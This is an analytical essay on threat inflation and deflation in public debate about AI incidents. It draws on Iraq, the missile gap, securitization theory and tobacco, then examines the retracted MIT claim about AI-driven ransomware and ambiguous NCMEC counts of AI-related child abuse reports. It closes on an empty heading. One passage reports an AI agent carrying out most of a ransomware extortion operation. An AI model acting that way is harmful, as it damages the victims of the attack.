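# Threat inflation and deflation in public debate about AI incidents

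## What threat inflation, threat deflation and securitization mean

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system causes harm, nearly causes it, or behaves in a test in a way that suggests it could. Few people can examine an incident themselves, because private companies own the logs, the model and usually the computers involved. The public relies instead on press releases, security reports, interviews and news stories based on them. Most of those who supply this information are interested parties, meaning that they gain or lose money, power, votes or standing depending on whether others believe their claims. A security firm sells protection, an AI company sells the model, campaigners want a law passed, and officials want authority or a budget.

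Foreign policy scholars have long studied the same problem, because governments hold most of the evidence about foreign enemies and also decide what to do about them. Two bodies of their research apply to AI. Research on threat inflation compares what speakers claim with what the evidence supports. Securitization theory explains how a society comes to treat an issue as an emergency, whether or not the evidence justifies it.

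### Threat inflation

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger or more urgent than a disinterested reading of the evidence at the time would justify. The wording follows Thrall and Cramer's *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (2009), which describes an attempt by elites to create concern beyond the "scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". Thrall and Cramer concede that several of their contributors find this definition imperfect. One problem is that "attempt" suggests intent, but people also exaggerate dangers they sincerely fear.

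Thrall and Cramer sort the explanations for inflation into four families. Realists, who see states as coping with danger under no higher authority, trace it to uncertainty, because leaders who cannot know a rival's intentions plan for the worst case. Psychologists attribute it to errors in reasoning. Writers on domestic politics point to incentives such as elections and budgets, and constructivists point to the shared beliefs that make some dangers seem plausible to a society. The psychologists' work on motivated bias, which protects a person's ego or justifies an earlier decision, applies directly to companies and campaign groups. Someone with such a bias can act in their own interest while sincerely believing that they serve a cause, so proof of a speaker's sincerity does little to show that the claim is sound.

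The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann offers a stricter test. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, gives four marks that separate inflation from ordinary caution, any one of which is enough:

- The claim goes beyond the range that disinterested experts would credit as plausible.
- The speaker takes the worst case on a whole series of factual questions that have little to do with one another.
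- The speaker accepts alarming evidence on easier terms than reassuring evidence.
- The argument runs in a circle. Officials in the Bush administration cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that Iraq had banned weapons, and cited the weapons as evidence of the intentions.

Outsiders can apply the test about worst cases even if they cannot check any of the individual claims, because the pattern is visible from public statements alone.

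### Why open debate did not correct the case for war in Iraq

In theory, a democracy should weed out inflated claims. Opposition politicians, reporters and independent experts examine the government's evidence, and voters, who would bear the burden of a war, reject arguments that don't hold up. Political scientists call this the marketplace of ideas. Kaufmann asked why it failed in 2002 and 2003, when the Bush administration persuaded most Americans that Iraq posed an immediate danger. He found that hardly any of the administration's claims survived scrutiny, and that evidence available before the war, inside and outside the government, would have refuted most of them.

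In Kaufmann's account, the debate until 2002 was about whether the United States could contain Iraqi aggression in the Middle East, and most experts thought it could. Officials then shifted the debate to whether anyone could deter Hussein from attacking Americans directly. A faction that is losing on a settled question can often win by raising a second question that splits the opposing majority. Few voters had firm views on the new question, and politicians did not want to look soft by arguing that a dictator would be prudent.

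Much of the remaining threat inflation came from how officials controlled information. Shortly before Congress voted in October 2002, the administration released part of an intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons but kept forty caveats and dissents secret. In one dissent, the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that the aluminium tubes at the centre of the nuclear argument were not for nuclear use. The public could not read the dissents until July 2003, after the invasion. Officials also publicised stories from Iraqi exiles whose organisation stood to benefit from Hussein's fall, although analysts at two intelligence agencies had repeatedly warned that such sources were unreliable.

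The White House also had more authority than any of its critics. When international inspectors reported that Iraq had no active nuclear programme, Vice President Cheney attacked their record, though Kaufmann judges it to have been better than the alarmists' record. In a December 2002 poll, Americans said they would trust the administration over the inspectors by 52 percent to 36.

The institutions that should have challenged the claims about Iraq were weak. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings between July and October 2002, and none questioned the claims about Hussein's intentions or the nuclear threat. In a study of two weeks of network television news, more than half of the 393 quoted sources were US officials, and 4 percent were sceptical Americans. Kaufmann adds that the shock of the September 11 attacks may have made the public less sceptical. Support for an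 invasion rose from about 50 percent in August 2002 to 66 percent in March 2003. Early in 2004, after searches had found no such weapons, 57 percent of Americans still believed that Iraq had possessed them.

In *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann 2005), the political scientist Ronald Krebs offered a competing explanation and Kaufmann replied. Kaufmann also grants that one case cannot show whether such failures are normal. The parallel with AI is partial. A company reporting on its own model controls the evidence nearly as tightly as the White House did, but it has competitors with their own technical staff and lacks the presidential authority that made the White House's claims more credible.

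### The missile gap

An older case with better numbers began in August 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched the satellite Sputnik. Many Americans wrongly concluded that the Soviets were pulling ahead in missiles, and satellite photographs eventually showed the size of the error.

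Greg Thielmann, a former US diplomat and Senate intelligence staffer, reports the earliest forecasts in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Joan and John Bird report the 1960 forecasts in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history. An account released by the Defense Department covers the 1959 estimate, and a September 1961 memorandum in the State Department's published records covers the June 1961 estimate. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) is the revision that ended the controversy. The space historian Dwayne Day puts the final count at four in *Of myths and missiles*.

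| Date of estimate | Who made it | Soviet ICBMs or launchers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | Air Force | 500 in 1960 | Arms Control Association |
| Late 1957 | CIA | 100 in 1960 | Arms Control Association |
| 1959 | Official national estimate | 35 in mid-1960, 140–200 in mid-1961 | Defense Department |
| 1960 | Air Force | 35 in mid-1960, about 200 in mid-1961 | Bird and Bird |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | a few in mid-1960, about 50 in mid-1961 | Bird and Bird |
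| June 1961 | Official national estimate, amid disagreement | 50–100 in mid-1961 (agencies' own figures ran from "a few" to 125) | State Department |
| September 1961 | All agencies except the Air Force | 10–25 | State Department |
| September 1961 | Air Force, dissenting | about 50 in mid-1961 | State Department |
| Actual | | two at the end of 1960 | Arms Control Association |
| Actual | | four in all during the controversy | Day |

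Even the Army and Navy's 1960 forecast of about 50 missiles for mid-1961 was more than ten times too high, but the error alone does not make it inflated. The Soviets closed most of their territory to foreigners, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of factories turning out missiles like sausages. American spy planes could photograph only part of the country, and analysts could not show that the missiles did not exist without looking everywhere they might be. Bird and Bird call the estimates behind the gap "reasonable, although erroneous".

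The Air Force's figures are harder to excuse. In April 1960 an interagency working group reported that the Soviets had one operational ICBM site, the test range at Tyuratam, which contradicted the estimate in use at the time. By September 1961 the other agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers and forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963. The Air Force's intelligence chief still estimated about 50 and forecast about 250. The Air Force would have operated the American missiles built in response, and Bird and Bird find it unsurprising that the service that stood to benefit exaggerated the most. But the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for the same money, so low estimates served their interests too, and theirs were closer to the truth. An observer who knows a speaker's motive can predict which way the speaker is likely to lean, but still has to check whether the speaker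 is right.

Thielmann traces part of the error to a mismatched comparison. Analysts had been projecting how many missiles the Soviets could build, and the public compared that number with how many the United States planned to build, so a gap could appear even if nobody lied. The Defense Department did not begin to present a probable Soviet force instead of a possible one until January 1960. The same confusion of "could" with "will" recurs in discussions of AI, where people easily treat a laboratory test result as a prediction about the world.

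Politicians then took up the highest figures. John F. Kennedy, campaigning for president in October 1960, said on television that the Soviets would be ahead in these weapons in the early 1960s. The director of the CIA had briefed Kennedy on Soviet missiles that July. Day nonetheless argues that Kennedy could legitimately side with the Air Force, since definitive proof came only with a satellite mission in late 1961. A 1968 internal paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* concedes that the agencies' estimates contributed to the crisis but denies that they caused it.

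The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) argued that American analysts went on to underestimate Soviet deployments for far longer than the three years or so in which they had expected a missile gap. He said the belief that analysts constantly overestimated them was a myth. People who have just seen that one threat was inflated may discount the next one too heavily.

### Securitization

Nothing in the missile figures explains why a danger, once believed, should license emergency action. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde supplied the best-known account in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, and their approach is known as the Copenhagen School. Securitization, in their sense, is the process by which an issue comes to be accepted as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. It runs in steps:

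1. A speaker with some standing, the securitizing actor, takes up an issue.
2. The speaker names something that must survive, which theorists call the referent object. It may be a state, an economy or humanity.
3. The speaker presents the issue as a threat to that survival and insists that there is no time for ordinary procedure. This statement is a securitizing move.
4. An audience accepts the move or rejects it.
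5. If the audience accepts, the speaker or some other authority may take measures that normal politics would not allow, such as secrecy, emergency powers or war.

The fourth step decides the outcome because, according to the 1998 book, "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such". A company or senator who calls an AI model a threat to national survival has made a securitizing move, but whether anything follows depends on who is persuaded.

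According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), members of the school were wary of the process because they feared that the language of security puts the state at the centre and invites escalating responses outside legal and political limits. When a state arms itself out of fear, it alarms its neighbours, who then arm themselves too, leaving everyone less safe.

Thierry Balzacq, a Belgian political scientist, criticised the school's treatment of the audience. He argued that securitization is a strategic practice whose success depends on the circumstances, what the listeners already believe and the relative power of speaker and audience. A later review of the field, *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016), finds that the original theory says far too little about how a researcher would know that an audience had accepted a claim. It also points out that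 a speaker often faces several audiences at once, and that one of them, the enabling audience, has the power to authorise action. Its example is the British decision to invade Iraq, where Prime Minister Tony Blair failed to win the public's moral support but secured a vote in Parliament, which was enough to go ahead.

The dispute about audiences continues. In *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, Vuori (2025) distinguishes between a security claim's ability to frighten or persuade people and its ability to alter rights and duties. A minister who formally declares an emergency changes what the police may do even if nobody feels afraid. Vuori adds that a failed attempt to securitize an issue also changes the situation, since the next speaker can build on it.

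Securitization theory does not settle whether a threat is real. A real danger may never be accepted as a matter of survival, and an imaginary one may lead a state to mobilize its army. Threat inflation concerns how well a claim matches the evidence, while securitization concerns how the response matches the claim, so a finding about one does not determine the other.

### Cyber-doom

Computer security was the first digital field to which scholars applied these ideas at length. It resembles AI in that few outsiders can check an expert's account of an attack. Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum's 2009 article *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* describes three ways speakers construct a cyber threat. Hypersecuritization links failures into one vast imagined disaster, in which networks fail, then banks, then power and public order, with little precedent to check the story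 against. Appeals to everyday practice tie the danger to things ordinary users know, such as a stolen password, and make those users partly responsible for national safety. Technification leaves the question to specialists, whose knowledge the audience has to take on trust, and so removes it from political debate. The article's test case is the 2007 wave of attacks that knocked Estonian government, bank and news sites offline, which some commentators called the first cyberwar.

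Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins explicitly drew the link to Iraq in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011). They examined the American push for new cybersecurity powers, including an influential think-tank commission's report and a best-selling book by the former White House official Richard Clarke, and found predictions of catastrophe with little evidence readers could verify. Officials who had evidence said it was classified. Brito and Watkins warned that defence contractors would profit from the alarm, and asked the government to drop the apocalyptic language, declassify what it could, and stop grouping vandalism, theft, espionage and attacks on infrastructure together.

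Hackers later cut power to parts of Ukraine in 2015, and in 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine across the world and cost companies billions of dollars. These attacks show that some of the fears had a basis, but they do not supply the evidence that was missing from the public case in 2011, and neither came close to the societal collapse described in the doom scenarios. The demand to separate different harms has held up best, because a speaker who merges them can make the overall threat seem as frequent as the petty harms and as severe as the rare ones.

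### Threat deflation

Threat deflation means presenting a danger as smaller or less urgent than a disinterested reading of the evidence at the time would justify. Scholars have theorized it less than inflation, but Kaufmann's marks of inflation can be reversed to detect it. The claim falls below the range that disinterested experts would accept. The speaker assumes the best case on question after question, holds alarming evidence to a harsher standard than reassuring evidence, or argues in a circle, for example by citing the absence of reported harm as a reason not to look for any. A speaker can also inflate and deflate in the same argument. Kaufmann notes that the Bush administration exaggerated the danger from Iraq while describing the coming occupation as short and cheap.

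The tobacco industry's campaign is the best-documented case. By 1953 large studies of patients had linked smoking to lung cancer, and researchers had produced tumours by painting cigarette tar on mice. That year Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, wrote in an internal survey that the clinical data tended to confirm the link. In January 1954 the cigarette makers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, saying there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promising to pay for research. For decades they funded scientists who looked into other causes of cancer, and publicised every disagreement they could find. They only had to keep the question open, not convince people that cigarettes were safe. An executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969: "Doubt is our product". In 2006 a US federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies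 had deceived the public for half a century.

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway trace the same method, and some of the same scientists, through the disputes over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Manufactured doubt is hard to spot because disagreement and requests for more research are also normal in science. The double standard gave the tobacco companies away, as did the gap between what they said in public and what their own staff had told them.

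The case also shows that the same sentence can become deflation as the evidence grows. In early 1954 some disinterested scientists still considered the link to cancer unproven. Hardly any did after 1964, when the US Surgeon General's committee reviewed thousands of studies and found that smoking caused lung cancer.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts about its product and so spreads them. Such critics agree with promoters that a technology will transform society, but say the change will be bad. An advertising company, for instance, tells its customers that its software can steer what people buy. A critic who warns that the software controls people's minds endorses that sales pitch, though neither has measured whether the advertisements work. Vinsel also blamed academics, because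 universities win grants to study the ethics of each new technology, and promising larger effects strengthens an application.

Criti-hype is criticism that inflates a threat by overstating what a product can do. It can also deflate other threats, because attention to an imagined power draws attention away from the duller harms the product already causes. The label is easy to misuse, because anyone who wants to dismiss a warning can call it hype without examining the product. If the technology can do what its makers say, a critic who repeats their claim is correct. The charge is therefore convincing only with evidence that the capability is overstated.

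### The problem of the benchmark

Inflation and deflation are both departures from "a disinterested reading of the evidence", so identifying either one requires establishing what that reading would have been, which realists doubt anyone can do. According to Thrall and Cramer, realists hold that many interpretations of a threat are reasonable at the time, and that what looks like inflation is usually a disagreement about the worst case whose answer became clear only in hindsight.

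A claim has to be judged by the evidence available when the speaker made it, not by what happened later. A forecaster who gives a one-in-ten chance of a flood has not exaggerated just because the town stays dry, and a prediction based on a dream is still badly reasoned if the flood comes. Warnings are also harder to judge by outcomes because people may act on them. Programmers spent years before 2000 repairing software that could not handle the new date, so the small number of failures on 1 January is little evidence of how many there would have been without the repairs.

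Judgement is still possible despite this objection. Kaufmann's standard requires deciding only whether a claim fell outside the range of plausible readings, which can often be done even when the best reading is unclear. The estimates made at the time, the dissents to them and the standards the speaker applied to other evidence are all on record.

Two speakers can also have different evidence. Kennedy in 1960 did not know what the Air Force's analysts knew, and cigarette buyers had not read Teague's survey. It is fair to judge a speaker by what the speaker knew or could easily have found out, and an audience by what was public. This distinction matters a great deal for AI companies, whose staff can read logs and test results that outsiders cannot. A company may make a public statement that no outsider could fault but that inflates or deflates the threat relative to the company's own records.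 Later disclosures are therefore useful even where outcomes are a poor guide, because they can reveal what evidence the speaker had.

### Who gains from which claim

Motives do not settle whether a claim is true, as the Army and Navy's missile estimates showed, but knowing them helps a reader decide where to look for errors. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* argues that American leaders exaggerate threats to win support for policies they already favour. Thielmann's essay for the Arms Control Association extends this argument to the experts whom officials consult, who often work for the firms or military services that would receive the money if the threat were believed. In the AI debate, almost every party has reasons both to exaggerate threats and to understate them.

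| Party | Motives to exaggerate | Motives to play down |
|---|---|---|
| Security vendors | Fear of new attacks sells products and earns press coverage | A breach of the vendor's own systems, or of a customer's, costs it trust |
| AI companies | A dangerous model sounds like a powerful one; strict rules may burden smaller competitors more | Harm invites lawsuits, regulation and the loss of customers |
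| Rival AI companies | A competitor's failure may send them its customers | New rules would bind them as well, and they may have the same flaw |
| Critics of the industry | Alarming cases support the charge of recklessness | Those who call AI overhyped lose face if a system proves capable |
| Safety campaigners | Alarm brings attention, donations and legislation | False alarms damage credibility; some depend on access to companies |
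| Officials | A threat justifies powers and budgets, and silence before a disaster is costly | An incident may expose their own failures or scare off investment |
| News media | Frightening stories draw readers | Reporters need continued access to companies and officials |

### What scholars say about the securitization of AI

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Mónica Ulloa Ruiz and Guillem Bas Graells study how American institutions talk about AI as a security matter. They collected twenty-five texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. They tagged passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and counted which codes appeared together.

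Researchers have distinguished threat-based from risk-based language. Threat-based language identifies an opponent, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures. Risk-based language describes conditions that might lead to harm and calls for precautions, such as monitoring and safety margins, within ordinary government. Both differ from the language of normal politics, which treats an issue as one good to trade off against others. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used mostly risk-based language.

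The counts support this division. Across the texts, "risk" appeared about three times as often as "threat" (1,135 times to 383). In passages about regulation, it appeared about nine times as often (66 to 7). Passages about militarization mentioned an adversary 18 times, compared with once in passages about regulation. Speakers' vocabulary tends to match the kind of remedy they have in mind, although the counts cannot show which comes first.

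The authors found that the scientific organisations, by contrast, tended to present AI as a danger to all of humanity that calls for a joint response from all countries, which theorists call macrosecuritization. This conflicts with national securitization, because the scientists' proposals require governments to slow down and share what they know, while a government that treats AI as a contest with a foreign adversary has reason to move fast and keep secrets.

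Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favor managing risk. They argue that emergency framing can let governments justify authoritarian measures in the name of security, and that rivalry between states undermines the coordination a global danger requires. They want AI brought into conventional policymaking, without routine use of securitization, because they expect the results to last longer and attract more cooperation.

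The argument is persuasive about the costs of emergency politics, but it rests on an analysis of language, not a comparison of what the two approaches achieved. There is also a case for alarm. *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) finds rewards as well as risks in the long American habit of persuading through fear, using China and climate change as examples. Ordinary policymaking is slow, and companies that would prefer no rules can ask for calm and further study, much as cigarette makers did. If the evidence at the time did support an urgent danger, a speaker who insisted on treating it as routine would be deflating the threat.

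## Statistics: AI-driven ransomware and AI-related child abuse reports

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for restoring them. In April 2025, two MIT Sloan researchers and two employees of Safe Security, a company that sells AI-based software for estimating cyber risk, published *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). They reported analysing more than 2,800 ransomware incidents and finding that attackers who use AI were behind 80.83 percent of them. The paper's own tables and footnotes show that the figure is wrong.

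### Where the 80 percent came from

The paper labelled certain criminal groups as AI users and counted every attack by those groups as AI-driven, without checking each attack for signs of AI. Under this method, a gang that once used a chatbot to polish an email would have a whole year of attacks counted as AI-driven. Several of the largest gangs also rent their software to affiliates who carry out the attacks, so the gang's label is even weaker evidence that AI was used in any one attack.

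The paper gives 2,811 as the total number of ransomware incidents recorded in 2023 and 2024, but the 2024 attacks by the ten "AI-associated" groups in a later table add up to the same number. Leaving out two of those groups, Play and Medusa, gives 2,272, the number the paper attributes to AI users. The 80.83 percent is therefore the share of eight groups among ten in a single year. It cannot be a share of all ransomware, because the total excludes every other group. Over both years, the same ten groups carried out 5,562 attacks.

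The footnotes give a source for each of the eight labels:

| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Source cited for the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| BlackBasta | 189 | US government advisory |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | A security vendor's account of stopping an attack |
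| DragonForce | 84 | A security vendor's page on one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | A security vendor's research calling the group AI-powered |
| **Eight groups labelled as AI users** | **2,272** | |
| Play | 340 | none |
| Medusa | 199 | none |
| **All ten groups** | **2,811** | |

The advisories come from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and none of them mentions AI, according to Gooding (2025) in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*. The four groups for which the paper cites those advisories account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, or about three quarters. FunkSec, the only group whose cited source has a title that describes existing AI use, accounts for 74. The paper also cites a Microsoft post and a GitHub list for a larger set of 29 attackers, but as Gooding points out, it never defines what makes an attacker "AI-enabled".

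Its examples have the same weakness. Siegel and colleagues describe NotPetya and WannaCry, another self-spreading program from 2017, as AI-powered. They cite the Maze gang's altering of its code as AI-powered evasion, although virus writers did the same in the 1990s. They also include Emotet, a criminal network that the authorities had dismantled years before. Near the end they list functions "observed in controlled environments" alongside real attacks, which repeats the missile-gap error of mixing what an opponent could do with what it does.

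### How the figure spread and why MIT withdrew it

The wording grew stronger within the paper itself and again as the figure spread. The body attributes 80.83 percent of events to "threat actors utilizing AI", while the executive summary says that AI "drives" 80 percent of attacks. The authors' research group then told its members, in Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025), that 80 percent of ransomware attacks "are now powered by AI". An MIT Sloan blog post used a similar sentence in its title, according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, which excerpts a report by the technology site The Register. By September the trade press was also repeating the figure. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that the statistic "isn't theoretical", and Rosenquist (2025) took it as a sign that criminals were adopting AI faster than the industry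 had predicted.

Specialists objected in late October. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and said that it described almost every major gang as using AI without evidence. The paper had cited CISA for the claim that a gang called REvil used AI to set its ransom demands. Beaumont replied that REvil did not, that CISA had never said it did, and that the gangs in question were running before generative AI became popular. Marcus Hutchins, who became known for stopping WannaCry, attacked the paper's method. He said that it seemed to count any use of AI and never explained how a group's use of AI had been established.

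MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October. A note in its place said the paper was "being updated based on some recent reviews", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Michael Siegel, the lead author, told the press that the main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it". If there is not yet a way to measure it, the paper's figure, given to two decimal places, cannot be a measurement. MIT Sloan also removed the figure from its own article, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*. In May 2026 the editor's note on that article still said the paper was being updated, and no revised version seems to have appeared.

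Safe Security had an obvious interest in the result. It sells AI for managing cyber risk, which the paper ends by urging organisations to adopt, and the paper's references include the company's marketing material. Gooding adds that the MIT programme is a consortium in which companies pay to collaborate on working papers, and that readers easily mistake MIT's name for peer review. These ties were a reason to check the number, but the case against it rests on the labels and the total. The claim lay outside the range that disinterested experts found plausible, and its authors held alarming evidence to a very low standard, both of which Kaufmann counts as marks of threat inflation.

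### What investigators of real attacks found

Firms that investigate break-ins have better evidence, because they examine the victims' systems. Mandiant, which Google owns, bases its yearly report on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. In the cases where Mandiant could tell how the attackers got in, 32 percent involved exploiting a software flaw and 11 percent involved deceiving someone by telephone, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In a post introducing the report, Google Cloud says that attackers increasingly use AI, especially in the early stages of an attack, but that 2025 was not the year in which breaches were the direct result of it. Google profits both from fear of attacks and from confidence in AI, so it has reasons both to exaggerate and to play down AI's role in attacks.

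Gooding reviews the 2025 reports from the EU's cybersecurity agency and Verizon. Neither contains evidence that AI was running ransomware attacks on a large scale. Verizon found ransomware in 44 percent of confirmed breaches, and the EU agency describes criminals using AI to write deceptive emails and clone voices. A survey sponsored by the security vendor CrowdStrike measured security chiefs' fears rather than their experience of attacks, and 38 percent of them named AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern.

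A correct figure to replace 80 percent cannot be calculated from this evidence. Investigators see the traces an attacker leaves on a victim's network, but they usually cannot tell whether a chatbot helped write the email or the code. AI may play some part in a large share of attacks. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that through 2025 attackers mostly got in by familiar routes and AI seldom ran the attack.

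Announcements of the first AI-run attack also needed correcting. In 2025 the security company ESET reported the first known AI-powered ransomware, and one of its researchers believed that criminals were already using it. The software turned out to be a New York University prototype, as reported in Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*. ESET maintained that it was still the first known example. That is defensible as a claim about the software, but the prototype is not evidence that criminals were using AI-powered ransomware.

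A real case came in late June 2026. The security firm Sysdig reported that an attacker it calls JadePuffer had used an AI agent, a model that carries out a series of actions by itself, for most of an extortion operation, from exploring the network to delivering the ransom note. CyberScoop noted that the agent did not perform every step. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), from the security firm Expel, quotes a colleague who thought that a person was still directing the agent, and that this person was unskilled because they had kept no means of unlocking the files. Even by Sysdig's account, this was the first case of its kind, and it came more than a year after the MIT paper had said that AI was "now automating entire attack sequences". Such attacks may become common, but that would not make the 2025 figure accurate for 2024.

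### AI-related reports of child sexual abuse

A larger misunderstanding, which nobody was using to sell a product, began in the summer of 2025. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the US clearing house where online companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material. It has tracked reports connected with generative AI since 2023. Its *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 such reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

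In July 2025 The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports "of AI-generated CSAM" (child sexual abuse material) in half a year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The Star in Malaysia also ran the article, as *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025). In September, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025) gave a lower count for the half-year, 440,419, up from 6,835 a year earlier. NCMEC more carefully described the reports as "related to" exploitation, but it did not say what they contained, and one of its officials said the statistics "represent children experiencing unthinkable harm".

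Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, had reason to doubt the usual reading because her interviews with companies and NCMEC had shown that companies tick the reporting form's single "Generative AI" checkbox for very different things. Her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* mentions newly generated images, written requests for such images, attempts to upload old abuse images to an AI tool, and old images found in a model's training data. NCMEC had known about the ambiguity since at least February 2025.

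Bloomberg found the explanation in January 2026, in an investigation that The Star republished as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Amazon had been scanning material collected from outside sources, including the public web, before training its models on it. Software compared each file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and Amazon reported the matches. Amazon said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. The reports also included almost no information about where the files came from, and NCMEC said it could do nothing with them.

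Within a year, Amazon said that most of these reports involved neither AI-made abuse images, as first believed, nor real ones in training data, as the correction had held. It had told Bloomberg that it set its scanner to flag even doubtful matches, which produced many false alarms. After people reviewed the files, Amazon announced in its transparency report for 2025 that 99.60 percent of the 1,098,047 training-data reports were mistaken. It confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 1,093,671. In April 2026, Amazon (2026) gave the same numbers in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, who had asked for an explanation. The Senate Judiciary Committee later repeated them as Amazon's own finding, and no outsider seems to have checked them.

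NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), published on 31 March, separated Amazon's reports from the rest:

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible abuse material in Amazon's training data | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material in other training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it by uploading images with text prompts | over 30,000 |
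| Users altering abuse files with AI tools, without prompts | over 145,000 |
| Other AI-related exploitation, such as abusive chats | 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little detail to say what kind | over 133,000 |

The 1.5 million figure therefore included every report in which AI played any part, including AI development. It does not measure the number of images, offenders or children, and most of the reports resulted from one company's choice of scanner settings. The yearly totals also do not give a reliable growth rate. According to Pfefferkorn, Amazon's AI division had already filed 30,759 reports in 2024, so the earlier total may have some of the same problem.

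The remaining numbers are still serious. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports of people possessing, generating or trying to generate AI abuse material, nearly three times the total for all AI-related reports in 2024. In January, Pfefferkorn concluded that such reports were "very low-volume" and that there had never been a massive increase. The March figures do not support that conclusion, though it was a fair inference from what an NCMEC official had just told Bloomberg. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 identified victims, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

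The checkbox also misses cases. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files had marked only about 11,000. The checkbox therefore produced an overstated total even though most of the individual AI-generated files went unmarked.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, avoids part of this difficulty because its analysts assess the images and videos themselves. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* records 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, and analysts placed 65 percent of the AI videos in the most severe legal category. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that 4,586 of the 449,298 still images of abuse recorded in 2025, or about 1 percent, were AI-generated. The IWF cautions that its video total depends partly on where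 its analysts look and what the public reports, but such a large increase is hard to explain by searching alone, especially since several freely available video models came out in 2025.

Amazon could have ended the confusion in 2025 by briefly explaining its scanning. When the Times asked for comment, it pointed to reports it had posted online. NCMEC, which receives money from Amazon and has an Amazon representative on its board, told Pfefferkorn that it learned of the false alarms only in January 2026. By then, the press release for a Senate bill had cited the Times article as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating.

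### Yearly counts of AI incidents

Journalists and policymakers also cite the number of AI incidents per year. In the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) reported a 50 percent rise and named deepfake scams and delusions caused by chatbots among the growing harms. Such counts usually come from collections like the AI Incident Database, where volunteers submit news stories about harm involving AI and editors group stories about the same event.

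An event enters such a database only if someone notices the harm, connects it with AI and tells a reporter, and an editor then accepts the story. A change at any of these steps changes the count. Suppose AI causes 1,000 harmful events a year and 2 percent of them reach the database, producing 20 entries. If growing interest in AI raises the share to 3 percent the next year, the same number of events produces 30 entries, a 50 percent increase.

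NCMEC's figures on another crime show how large this effect can be. Online platforms filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. Congress made such reports compulsory between those years, and NCMEC attributes the increase to the new law, not to a twelvefold growth in trafficking.

The count also doesn't account for how much people use AI. If incidents rise by 50 percent while use doubles, incidents per use fall by a quarter, even though total incidents have grown. The rate matters for judging how dangerous AI is to use, and the total matters for judging how much damage it does to society. The number of entries isn't enough to measure either, because a fraud with thousands of victims and a chatbot's embarrassing answer may each count as one entry.

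Press-based counts can understate harm too. A person whom a faulty screening program rejects for a job may never learn that software made the decision, and reporters lose interest in a type of scam once it is familiar. The entries are good evidence that a kind of harm occurs, and they give a minimum number of cases. Calculating a rate would require compulsory reporting and a measure of use. Aviation regulators have both, so they can divide accidents by flights.

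## Anthropic's report of an AI-run espionage campaign, November 2025

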